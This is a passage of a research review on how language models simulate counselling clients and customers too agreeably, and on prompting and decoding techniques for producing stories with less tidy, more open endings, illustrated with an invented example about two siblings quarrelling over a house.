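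*PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) draws three warning signs in simulated clients from earlier research: they disclose too readily, accept a new way of seeing their problem without resistance, and resolve their core issues in one session. The paper attributes much of this to how the simulators are designed. Most give the model the client's whole history at the start, so it can mention a childhood rejection as easily as a bad night's sleep.

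Their own simulator attaches a trust threshold to each memory. The client's trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4 and rises or falls by up to half a point after each exchange. A simulated Marta might talk about her insomnia straight away but not mention the quarrel with Piet until trust reached 3.5. If the counsellor asked about her brother too early, she might go quiet, change the subject or snap. In tests on 40 clinical situations, these clients seemed more realistic than those from earlier simulators. The simulator makes the client's behaviour depend on the counsellor's by explicitly tracking trust, which Gong and colleagues' added paragraphs did not do. Nobody has yet tested it with their measure of responsiveness.

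### What trainees learn from a simulated client

If simulated clients give in quickly, students may expect real people to do the same and be unprepared when someone refuses. This fear is reasonable, but the best experiment on trainees found a different problem.

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated clients, with or without a model's feedback on each message. Each novice also had one conversation with a simulated client before the practice and one after it, and automatic classifiers scored the novices' messages.

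The share of messages showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points among those who practised without feedback and rose by 5.4 points among those who received it, although that rise alone could be due to chance. The difference between the groups was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Inappropriate suggestions fell by nearly six points in both groups.

The researchers designed the simulated clients to resist advice, and the novices learned to give less of it. But the clients reacted the same way to empathetic and unempathetic messages, so the novices had no reason to keep trying to be empathetic. Louie and colleagues think this likely explains the decline in empathy, along with the last client being less forthcoming and so drawing more questions. Meanwhile, the group without feedback became more confident in its ability to help clients explore their feelings.

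This shows that practising with an unresponsive client can do harm, at least over a 75-minute session. It isn't evidence about cheerful clients, and the researchers did not follow the novices into conversations with real people. It does suggest that adding resistance fixes only part of the problem, because a client who refuses everything can be as unresponsive as one who agrees to everything.

One participant objected that the clients kept refusing politely, as if in a loop. The participant thought most real people would lie after the third or fourth question and promise to follow the advice "just to get you to shut up". So a realistic client may sound agreeable without meaning it, which this participant thought the simulated clients could not do. The patients in SimPatient were also bad at lying.

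The danger for models is similar but less well tested. Gong and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on conversations in which clients recover on schedule may learn when clients usually improve without learning what helps them. They did not train a chatbot to test this.

The evidence is better on how simulated clients affect test results. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, observe that simulated clients often turn from resistance to compliance within a few messages, which makes a counsellor model appear to succeed. They built a client whose resistance depends on its beliefs. For example, if it expects people to dismiss it, a dismissive message makes it defensive. They tested 19 counsellor models with this client and with a cooperative one.

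Models built for counselling generally lost more marks with the resistant client than the researchers' own system did. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 scored highest on most measures, but they mainly explained psychology and asked for information, and the client stayed cooperative for more than 70% of its turns. Qin and colleagues call this avoidance, but it could also be tact, since a counsellor who upsets people less will meet less resistance. The simulated client cooperates unless a message touches a sensitive belief, so bland questions keep it cooperative. DeepSeek-v3.2 both played the clients and gave the marks, so the high scores could partly reflect its biases.

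### When the model is the counsellor

People also turn to chatbots for their own emotional support. Suppose Marta writes that she keeps thinking about her mother's piano and doesn't know whether to answer Piet's messages. In a familiar sort of reply, the chatbot might say that this sounds really hard and that her memories are a beautiful way of keeping her mother close, then list five steps for reconnecting with her brother. The tone is kind, but the reply presents her grief as something positive before she has had time to describe it. It also treats reconnecting as decided, though she hasn't said she wants to.

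The Japanese experts saw something similar in the six sessions where GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor with only a minimal instruction. They found that it hurried towards solutions and relied on generic encouragement. In one session, a client hesitated to ask a supervisor to clarify vague instructions, and the counsellor offered several strategies before fully acknowledging the hesitation.

In another six sessions, the same model had to reflect back twice what the client had said before asking each question, and to explore their hopes and what they had already tried before discussing next steps. Slowing the counsellor down evidently helped, as the experts' average overall rating rose from 2.39 to 3.22 out of 5. They still found the reflections shallow and the sequence monotonous.

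Kiuchi and colleagues then had four models from 2026 rate the same sessions. The models gave much higher marks than the experts did, and also disagreed about which counsellor was better.

| Average overall rating (out of 5) | Minimal instruction | Structured instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
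| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 rated the counsellor that hurried clearly higher, Opus 4.8 rated the two about equally, and only Gemini ranked them in the same order as the experts. The models often cited a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress to a plan as strengths. With six sessions of each kind, the exact gaps are uncertain, but the experts' preference was strong and consistent across several statistical checks.

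The model judges also gave average marks of 4 or more for "softening sustain talk", which means responding well when a client argues against changing. The clients hardly ever argued, so the counsellors had few chances to show this skill. The experts gave lower marks and barely agreed with one another, as one would expect with so little to judge.

The models did better on narrower questions. Like the experts, all four rated the structured counsellor higher for empathy and for working in partnership with the client. Training a support chatbot on a judge's overall score could therefore teach it to rush people towards a plan, while training it on separate scores for empathy and partnership would discourage this. Kiuchi and colleagues did not train a chatbot on either kind of score.

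## Simulated customers who rarely refuse

Counselling clients have usually come for help, so it is realistic for a simulated client to be somewhat willing to accept it. But a customer may want nothing, so a model that plays one to test or train a sales or service agent has to be able to refuse.

In most of these tests, the simulated customer receives a goal, such as returning a lamp, and pursues it to the end. When researchers bring in people for comparison, they give those people a goal too. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that nobody in this arrangement can decide against buying.

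Chen instead used 2,790 real conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and parents seeking a partner for an adult son or daughter. The parent paid in 793 of them. Chen cut these off at the payment so that later messages couldn't reveal the outcome.

For the main experiment, Chen stopped each of 374 conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers, at three points: 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages. At each point, Claude received the real conversation so far and a profile of the family, and wrote the parent's next message. A language model then labelled both Claude's message and the parent's real one on a scale of engagement: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The bias is the score of Claude's message minus the score of the real one.

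In one conversation the real parent wrote "Busy", which counts as resisting and scores 0. The simulated parent asked "How much?", which counts as considering and scores 3, so the bias at that point is +3. If the conversation's other two points had biases of 0 and +1, its average bias would be about +1.3.

The same model labels both messages, which follow the same history. If that model is generally too generous, subtracting one score from the other mostly cancels the error. The error doesn't cancel if the model misreads curt messages in particular. For example, a parent who writes "Busy" may simply be at work.

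| | Eventual buyers | Eventual non-buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average bias | +0.09 | +0.40 |
| Resisting (real → simulated) | 16.0% → 13.6% | 25.1% → 13.5% |
| Considering (real → simulated) | 33.7% → 46.6% | 21.9% → 40.1% |

For people who never bought, the simulator produced about half as much resistance as the real conversations and nearly twice as much deliberation. It didn't add sales, since 4.3% of non-buyers' messages were labelled "deciding" in both the real and simulated conversations. The results were almost the same when a DeepSeek model played the parents. When a DeepSeek model labelled the messages instead, both biases were higher, but the gap between the groups was similar.

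The paper's measurements don't fully support its title. Every comparison comes at a point where the real parent sent another message, so the experiment can't show whether a simulated parent would stop replying when a real one does. The simulated parents also resisted in more than an eighth of their messages.

### What an average can hide

The bias of +0.09 for buyers is small only because it averages errors in opposite directions. The simulated buyers were keener than the real ones at the first two points (+0.20 and +0.28) but more hesitant at the third (−0.20), when the real buyers were close to paying. For non-buyers, the bias rose from +0.25 to +0.50.

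Errors can cancel across people too. In a second version of the prompt, Chen told the simulator that real parents may be uninterested, stall or change the subject, and that it shouldn't fake interest to be polite. Across 200 conversations, the average bias shrank from +0.24 to −0.04. But it was +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, so the gap between the groups had barely changed (0.29, compared with 0.30 before). A developer who checked only the average would think the simulator was fixed, even though it was now too reluctant when playing people who went on to buy.

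Chen concludes that the simulator learned to act uninterested but not who should be uninterested, and that prompting can't solve this. The gap is a poor test of that claim, because even a perfect simulator would have one. Suppose a hundred parents have had identical conversations up to some point. Fifty then write "Busy" and never buy, and fifty write "How much?" and later pay. Nothing in the conversation so far distinguishes the two groups, so a perfect simulator writes each reply half the time and scores 1.5 on average. That average is right overall, but it is 1.5 too high for the non-buyers and 1.5 too low for the buyers, which makes a gap of 3. The gap should also widen late in a conversation, when people's messages reveal most about what they will do, and in Chen's data it did.

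The overall bias is therefore better evidence of a fault. It is clearly positive under the original prompt, but there may be little of it under the second. Chen's sample had about as many buyers as non-buyers, but only 28% of the parents in the full collection paid. Weighting the results to match the full collection's share of buyers gives an average bias of +0.31 with the original prompt and +0.02 with the second.

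One result still suggests that the simulator failed to use information in the earlier messages. Under the first prompt, simulated customers resisted equally often in both groups, while real non-buyers resisted considerably more than real buyers. A parent who has already sent two curt replies is presumably less likely to pay, and a good simulator would take that into account. Chen did not measure how well the earlier messages predict the outcome, so it is unclear how much of the gap a better simulator could close.

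The evidence also comes from one author and one company. Chen notes that parents in that country and line of business often refuse indirectly. No human has checked the model's labels, and outsiders can't easily check them because the raw conversations are private.

### Customers with a task to complete

Far more research concerns simulated users who do have a goal. Much of it uses τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. A model plays a customer who wants, say, to exchange a lamp or change a flight, and a program checks whether the company's database is correct at the end. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching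 77.8% with the easiest.

One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account, and later the participant wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. In the same role, GPT-4o answered the agent's request in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, later thanked the agent, and finished in three turns. Across the tasks, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

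*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar excess of politeness on 18 of the retail tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were polite in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for human users. But politeness by itself probably doesn't make a customer much easier to serve. When the researchers told the simulated user to use politeness sparingly, the agent's success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%.

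It probably matters more that simulated customers give clear and complete information. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who was at fault. The user alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people but only 40.0% of those with simulated users. People misread the task, left something out or did only part of what the instructions asked. An agent that is good at recovering from such mistakes would gain little from that skill in a test with simulated users.

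Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. They sorted the tasks by how often the agent had completed them in five simulated runs. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation and 39.0% of the time on those it had completed in three of the five runs. Part of this pattern would appear with any kind of user, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may partly have been unlucky. With only three tasks at each level, a few such cases could matter a lot.

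The average also doesn't show differences between people, and a test with a single simulated customer can't detect them. In the American group, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

### One agent, many scores

The choice of simulator can change a score as much as a new agent would. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

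Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, found a much wider range. Their agent, GPT-5.5, succeeded between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer, but only about 48% of the time with two small open models. They give 63.6% as the success rate with human customers, the same figure that Zhou and colleagues measured with the older GPT-5.2. If it is the same measurement, some of the gap between people and the leading models comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent. The range among the simulators doesn't depend on the human figure.

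A simulated customer can also be unrealistic when the agent scores low with it. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other teams had trained to imitate users or write like people, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. They attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One of the models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

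Models also don't always give in easily. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared models and people bargaining over a price. GPT-4.1 mini hardly held its ground as a buyer, while GPT-4o mini was slightly more rigid as a seller than the human negotiators were.

To correct the faults they had found, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the simulated customers' overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Chen's second prompt similarly made buyers too reluctant.

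The people in the human baseline may also have been easier to serve than real customers. They were paid to play a part, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which a model judged that they had played it well enough. The data has no equivalent of a real customer who gets bored halfway through or never knew quite what they wanted.

### Real complaints

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that also sells goods, instead of role-play. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, follows 200 users for three months. A model receives a user's history and must predict the user's next action, such as liking a video, buying something or writing to customer service.

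The researchers describe a "Utopian" tendency in the customer-service messages. Real users often expressed strong negative emotions, while the models' versions of the same users were more polite and mostly neutral or positive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the sentiment. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers had removed hateful and violent content from the real records.

The models also greatly overestimated how often users would respond positively. Real users liked, bought or otherwise responded positively to fewer than 10% of the things they saw. A company that wants to know which customers it is about to lose would learn little from such a simulation.

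The simulated users were also too much alike, a problem of flattening rather than positivity. For real users, the variation in one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people. For simulated users, the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.87, so two different users differed only a little more than one user did from one occasion to the next.

### Training on an easy customer

A developer who knows a test is too easy can discount the score. Training with simulated customers is harder to correct, because the agent learns to do whatever works on them.

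In Chen's data, 45.3% of real parents' replies counted as "considering" after the agent pitched the service, compared with 75.2% of simulated parents' replies. After the agent pressed for a decision, the figures were 41.4% and 52.1%. Real parents showed about the same interest after either move, while simulated parents showed much more after the pitch. An agent trained on simulated parents and rewarded for interest could therefore learn to pitch more than it should.

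Chen goes further and argues that the simulator rewards tactics that lose real customers. The figures don't show that for pitching. Real parents resisted after 11.8% of pitches, hardly more than after neutral questions (10.6%). They resisted more when the agent pressed for a decision (18.9%), but the simulator understated resistance by the same 8.2 points after neutral questions as it did after that pressure. Chen also didn't train an agent to see what it would learn.

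Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used reinforcement learning to train several copies of a small general assistant, changing only the simulated user. One copy's score from model judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with an ordinary chat model told to play a user. They then had 283 people write blog posts, stories and personal statements with pairs of assistants. People preferred that copy to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance.

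The judges alone can't explain the failure, because the same judges scored a second copy that did improve. This copy was trained with a simulated user fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots, and it beat the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time. It also scored as well as the first copy with the role-playing user, even though it hadn't trained with that user. With the more realistic user, the first copy scored almost ten points lower than the second.

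Using a larger role-playing model made no clear difference, but giving the role-playing user personalities, such as an impatient one, helped on a benchmark of real requests. The assistant trained with these personalities beat the untrained assistant 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the one trained with the plain role-playing user and 68.4% for the one trained with the fine-tuned user.

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, had more success with personalities. They used an automated search to find personality descriptions that made simulated users behave like a varied group of real ones, judged by features such as message length and how often users push back. They report that training an agent on these simulated users raised its success with live participants by 23% compared with training on the default ones.

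Simply making users more difficult is less promising. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly blanked out sentences in a simulated customer's replies before the agent received them. When each sentence had a 40% chance of being removed, the success rate of an agent trained on complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. Training on incomplete replies didn't help, as an agent trained that way succeeded 39.2% of the time under the same conditions. Another agent, when prompted that replies might be incomplete, asked for missing details five times as often, but its success rate barely changed.

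These customers were still fully cooperative, and only their messages were incomplete. Bao and colleagues did benefit somewhat from them by using a different training method, which compares what the agent did in similar situations instead of giving every step in a conversation the same credit. On booking tasks with damaged replies, the method raised a small agent's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8%.

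Phan and colleagues designed their own simulator, MIMESIS, to be difficult in a more humanlike way. They trained it on human conversations and on 13 habits they found in real users, including moving the goalposts and refusing to clarify a request. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across nine other simulators, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they did better with all nine. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, results with unfamiliar simulators pointed in the same direction as results with people. But all nine simulators were language models, and Phan and colleagues did not test the trained agents on human customers.

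## Changing the ending through prompts

Users can easily choose whether a story ends well or badly by saying so in the prompt. ChatGPT wrote unhappy endings for its fantasy stories whenever it was prompted to. An open ending is harder to get, and prompts for one range from a word about mood to a full plan of what happens and what stays hidden.

### Asking for a mood

In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini for stories with positive, negative and neutral endings, using prompts with and without the word "very", and scored the endings with VADER. The scores leaned positive even when they asked for a negative ending, and adding "very" made little difference. ChatGPT's fantasy endings, by contrast, had only been sorted into three classes, so a mildly sad ending counted the same as a devastating one. However, this was a side experiment with an old, small model,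 and VADER measures sentiment in fiction poorly.

A longer instruction can give the model a role. *Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reused the task from *Style over Story*, in which a model picks twenty requirements for a story from a list of 200. This time GPT-5 played four kinds of writer. The optimist was to leave readers uplifted, the pessimist to show good intentions failing, the "transgressive" writer to avoid easy resolutions, and the "conservative" writer to provide "unambiguous closure".

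| Role | Requirements ever chosen | Effective number | Shared by two plans (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic instruction | 123 | 42.8 | about 9 |
| Optimistic | 109 | 39.9 | about 10 |
| Pessimistic | 110 | 41.0 | about 10 |
| Transgressive | 111 | 41.9 | about 10 |
| Conservative | 87 | 33.3 | about 12 |

The effective number of requirements is the number that would give the same spread if the model chose each one equally often. It can't go below 20, because every plan contains 20 different requirements.

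The optimist and the pessimist chose from clearly different parts of the list, but their ranges of choices were equally narrow. A user who asks for pessimism a hundred times may therefore get a hundred similar gloomy plans. Telling the transgressive writer to avoid easy resolutions didn't widen the range either, and the role that required closure narrowed it most.

Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the instruction. Alibaba's Qwen-Max used all 200 requirements, with an effective number of 130. Asking for creativity narrowed the choices of four of the six models, and GPT-4.1's effective number fell from 84 to 51. The models planned the stories but didn't write them, so these results can't show how the endings would have turned out.

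Telling a model what not to write doesn't help much. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* reports that models kept producing similar narratives when told to avoid their earlier ones. A general instruction can also overcorrect. One made simulated buyers too reluctant, even when they were playing people who went on to pay.

### Asking for several endings

*Verbalized sampling*, the technique that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves the mood alone and asks for more than one answer. It works like this:

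1. The prompt asks for five responses to the same request, each with a number for its probability.
2. It can also ask for unusual responses only, for example ones with a probability below 10%.
3. A program draws one of the five, using either the stated probabilities or equal odds.

In their explanation, typicality bias leads a tuned model to answer a request for one story with the most typical story. The most typical answer to a request for a *range* of stories is a varied set, so the same bias produces variety. The model writes the probabilities as part of its answer, and they may not match how often it would actually write each story.

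Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, measured by how much the texts differed in meaning. People noticed a smaller change in stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories 2.74 for direct requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling. For jokes, the ratings were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so asking for a plain list produced nearly all the gain.

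One prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Three direct requests each produced a story in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one story in which a friend announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, one in which the last star in the universe goes out, and one in which a DJ collapses at his turntables. These ideas are plainly different, but the published passages are only openings, so they don't show whether the endings differ as much.

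The base model's variety seems to survive tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by Tülu 3, an open model, at successive stages of its training. The base model scored 45.4%, where 100% would mean completely unrelated texts. After preference training with DPO, poems requested directly scored only 10.8%, while those produced with verbalized sampling scored about 30%.

The researchers also tried the technique on an agreeable character. A model played a person being asked to donate to Save the Children. At each turn it proposed several replies, and the software drew one. The simulated donations came closer to those in real conversations, and the characters sometimes resisted or changed their minds, but the characters' language was still more complicated than real people's.

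### Later tests of the technique

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on requests for fiction from real chatbot users. Each model wrote 256 stories per request. The paper measures diversity as roughly the number of clearly different stories in the set, averaged over eight attributes such as setting, tone and resolution. A model judge scored quality out of 20.

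| | Opus 4.8: diversity | Opus 4.8: quality | GPT-5.5: diversity | GPT-5.5: quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 5.6 | 15.2 | 5.4 | 15.5 |
| Plain list | 9.7 | 11.8 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 8.3 | 14.1 | 8.7 | 15.6 |
| Randomised plan | 11.9 | 17.3 | 11.1 | 17.5 |

Verbalized sampling therefore still works on newer models, with some loss of quality for Opus. It also produced noticeably better stories than the plain list, but this advantage seems limited to longer writing. On ordinary open-ended chat requests, the plain list gave about twice as much diversity as verbalized sampling with Opus, and about 1.5 times as much with GPT-5.5. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* also found that on short questions with many correct answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse.

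Geng and colleagues propose the randomised plan in the last row. The model names four decisions that will shape the story, such as its setting or emotional resolution. For the first decision, it lists at least 32 options, and a random number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next decision that fit the choice already made, and so on. At the end, it proposes eight complete ideas, the generator picks one, and the model writes the story.

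The random choice has to be made outside the model. When Opus had to choose "at random" from its own lists, it favoured options near the middle, and the diversity score fell from 10.1 with the generator to 6.8. It is also better to roll a die when using verbalized sampling by hand, because a model asked to pick one of its own five endings may well return to its usual one.

None of these scores measures whether an ending stays open. Resolution is one of the eight attributes, but a set of stories can score well on it by resolving in many different ways. For example, Paul Christiano's wedding-party model would look more diverse if half its weddings took place on a beach, even though its endings would be no more open.

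### Planning what the reader won't learn

Sui and colleagues tried to make endings harder to guess by fixing more of the story in advance. Their method has three steps.

First, the model divides a published story into seven *beats*, or scene-level events. For each beat, it notes what happens, which narrative technique the author uses and what makes the moment memorable. In some runs the model reads the full text of a *New Yorker* story, and in others it gets only the title of a famous story, such as Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", and works from memory.

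Next, the model adapts this template to a new story idea. Sui and colleagues describe the result as a dense plan that sets out each beat's purpose, what the reader does or doesn't learn there, what creates the tension, and how the stakes rise. The prompt is much shorter. It contains the template and a request for the new story's most important structural beats. It doesn't mention secrets, so the model has to work out what to withhold.

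Finally, the model writes the story and follows the plan closely, with a general instruction to sustain tension.

Three models were tested on the 32 EQ-Bench prompts. The table gives the no-rate, the share of guesses about the ending that are still wrong, for the last fifth of the story. *New Yorker* stories average 0.607.

| | Without a plan | With a plan | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
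| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.137 | 0.340 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.296 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.443 | 41% |

Sui and colleagues write that their best result closes "roughly half" of the gap, which slightly overstates it. Over the whole story, Sonnet's average rose from 0.606 to 0.749, close to the magazine's 0.765. Planning therefore kept the middle of Sonnet's stories about as hard to predict as professional fiction but helped much less near the end. EQ-Bench scores didn't change by more than chance could explain.

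Borrowing structures can make stories repetitive. Sui and colleagues used only three famous titles and three *New Yorker* stories, so a large batch of new stories would share a few structures, and readers might come to recognise "The Lottery" in new settings. The researchers did not measure how alike the planned stories were.

But the borrowing was unnecessary. When Sonnet wrote its plan from the story idea alone, the late no-rate was 0.398 and the whole-story average was 0.728, and neither differed from the full method by more than chance could explain. A user can skip the first step and still get the benefit with one extra request to the model.

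The plan itself may not account for all of the improvement. The last step includes an instruction to sustain tension, which was missing from the prompts for the leaderboard's stories. If it was also missing from the prompts for the unplanned stories in this comparison, some of the improvement could come from that instruction.

The human ratings are a more serious reason for caution. The humanities scholars rated three planned stories and three unplanned ones, and the average ratings for tension were nearly the same, at 2.8 and 2.7 out of 5. The planned stories included both the highest-rated in the sample (4.8) and the lowest (1.4). Sui and colleagues also estimated the no-rates using the scholars' verdicts on guessed endings instead of the model's. The rate for planned stories fell from 0.69 to 0.58, while the rate for the others stayed at 0.67, so by human judgement the planned stories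 were easier to predict. With only six stories, this could easily be due to chance, and the researchers treat it as a caution. Even so, the evidence for the method comes almost entirely from a model's verdicts.

*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), which presents a method for guiding a story along a chosen trajectory, gives another reason to expect only modest gains. With Qwen3.5-27B as the writer, the method raised the surprise rating only from 2.13 to 2.23, and the coherence rating fell from 3.90 to 3.75. But the stories were about 250 words long, which leaves little room to withhold information from the reader.

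### Two versions of the bookshop

The story about the actor hiding in a Welsh bookshop shows what a plan can add. Sonnet's unplanned version ends on the quiet, ambiguous moment that the prompt asked for, as the two sit with their tea and neither suggests that he leave before the photographers do. But by then he has confided in her about his father, and her hands have shaken as she poured the tea, so the story has already settled its main question.

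In the planned version, the actor asks the owner whether she knows what it is like to be unsure you exist when no one is watching. She tells him about a cat that died three years ago. He buys a book of poetry for £4.50 and leaves. She enters the sale in the wrong column of her ledger, and the story ends: "She sat with the mistake for a moment before she fixed it." More than 85% of guesses about the ending were still wrong 85% of the way through the story. This version also includes the small scratch specified in the prompt, which the other version leaves out.

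The planned version still shows some of the model's habits, such as naming the bookseller Elara, but it never confirms the attraction between the two characters, so there is nothing to resolve.

### The quarrel over the house, prompted in three ways

The prompts and results in this example are invented, and a real model might do better or worse with any of them.

**A tone instruction.** The prompt asks for a bleak scene without a happy ending.

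> Rain ran down the kitchen window. "When you sold the house, you sold us," Marta said. She laid the brass key on the table and picked up her suitcase, and they never spoke again.

The scene is certainly bleaker, but its resolution is as tidy as the original one. The last sentence even closes off the future.

**Five weighted endings.** The prompt asks for five possible endings with probabilities.

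| Ending | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Piet apologises and gives Marta the brass key | 35% |
| They find a letter from their mother and read it together | 25% |
| Marta forgives him at the grave | 20% |
| Marta storms out, then rings from the airport to make up | 12% |
| Marta asks about the piano and Piet changes the subject | 8% |

All five endings are different, but four are reconciliations. Drawing one at random using the stated probabilities gives a reconciliation 92% of the time, and drawing with equal odds gives one 80% of the time. Asking only for endings with a probability below 10% would exclude the first four, but the model could replace them with stranger reconciliations. A user who wants an open ending still has to recognise the fifth and choose it.

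**A plan.** The prompt fixes what each of them hides, what neither of them gets and where the scene stops.

> Marta saw the house advertised in January, so when Piet rang in February she knew why and pretended to be busy. The reader learns this at the start, but Piet never finds out. The buyers offered to leave the piano out of the sale, but Piet didn't want to pay for a van. He never admits this, though halfway through Marta notices their mother's wardrobe in his hall. Marta gets no apology, and Piet gets no thanks for nursing their mother. Stop while he is looking for his car keys.

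The scene might then end like this:

> "You kept the wardrobe," Marta said.
>
> "They had their own."
>
> "And the piano?"
>
> "They wanted the place furnished." Piet felt in one coat pocket, then the other. "If you'd talked to me in February."
>
> "I didn't know what it was about."
>
> He lifted the newspaper, but the keys weren't under it.

Marta and Piet both lie in the last few lines. The reader knows about Marta's lie and can suspect Piet's. The plan doesn't mention sadness or darkness, and the scene could even be written as comedy.

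### Why events may work better than moods

Gemini's stories were bleak but still ended tidily, so a dark mood doesn't keep an ending open. Sui and colleagues' results suggest that a detailed plan delays resolution, at least by their measure. Nobody has compared a mood instruction with a plan of events using the same models and story ideas, so the claim that a plan works better is an inference.

There is some reason to think a specific plan works better than a request for bleakness. A model can satisfy a request for bleakness with rain and a harsh last line, which leaves every other decision open. A model that tends towards closure will probably make those decisions in its usual way. The plan for Marta and Piet rules out the decisions that would lead to a reconciliation. An apology from Piet would break an explicit instruction, but it would be acceptable if the prompt only asked for a bleak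 scene.

A plan also affects the whole scene. If Piet has a lie to protect from his first line, he has a reason to stay evasive throughout. If he instead softens early, the story is already heading towards the forgiving ending the model was told to avoid. This could explain why asking for an ambiguous ending changed only the last moment of the unplanned bookshop story.

Events are also easier to check than bleakness, which is a matter of taste. A user can tell whether Piet admitted the truth about the piano, and can ask for another draft if he did.

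The inference has limits, because a model that writes its own plan can put the reconciliation in the seventh beat and then follow the plan faithfully. If a person writes the plan instead, they have already invented much of the story. With a fixed plan, Marta and Piet might also keep their secrets on schedule without reacting to each other. Similarly, extra instructions changed when simulated counselling clients felt better but hardly made them more responsive to the counsellor.

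## Changing the ending through decoding, steering and retraining

A prompt changes only a model's input text. People who run an open model can also change how the software picks each word, alter the model's internal activations as it generates text, or train the model further.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the easiest of these settings to change. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the next word decides whether Marta and Piet make up after their quarrel over the house, and a tuned model gives the hopeful option 95% and the open one 5%. The hopeful option still has about 88% at a temperature of 1.5 and about 81% at 2.

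One word rarely determines how a story ends, either. If Marta walks out, the model can bring her back in the next paragraph. If it would do so 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, only 1% of the stories stay unresolved at that temperature, and about 3.5% at 1.5.

Raising the temperature increases the probability of nonsense far more. Suppose one sensible word has 99% of the probability and 10,000 unsuitable words share the other 1% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the unsuitable words together have about 50%. The usual remedy is to discard unlikely words first. But a cutoff that discards every word less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one would also rule out Marta's walkout.

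*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which higher temperatures made text less coherent without reliably making it more varied.

### Banning stock phrases

Some samplers go after a model's clichés directly. The one in *Antislop* (2025) works from a list of unwanted words, phrases and sentence patterns, such as "voice barely above a whisper". It waits until the model has written the whole phrase, goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and draws again. Because it waits, it doesn't block innocent uses of "voice". The adjustment is

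new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. At 0.1, the token becomes ten times less likely before rescaling. If the model draws the same token again anyway, the sampler lets the phrase stand.

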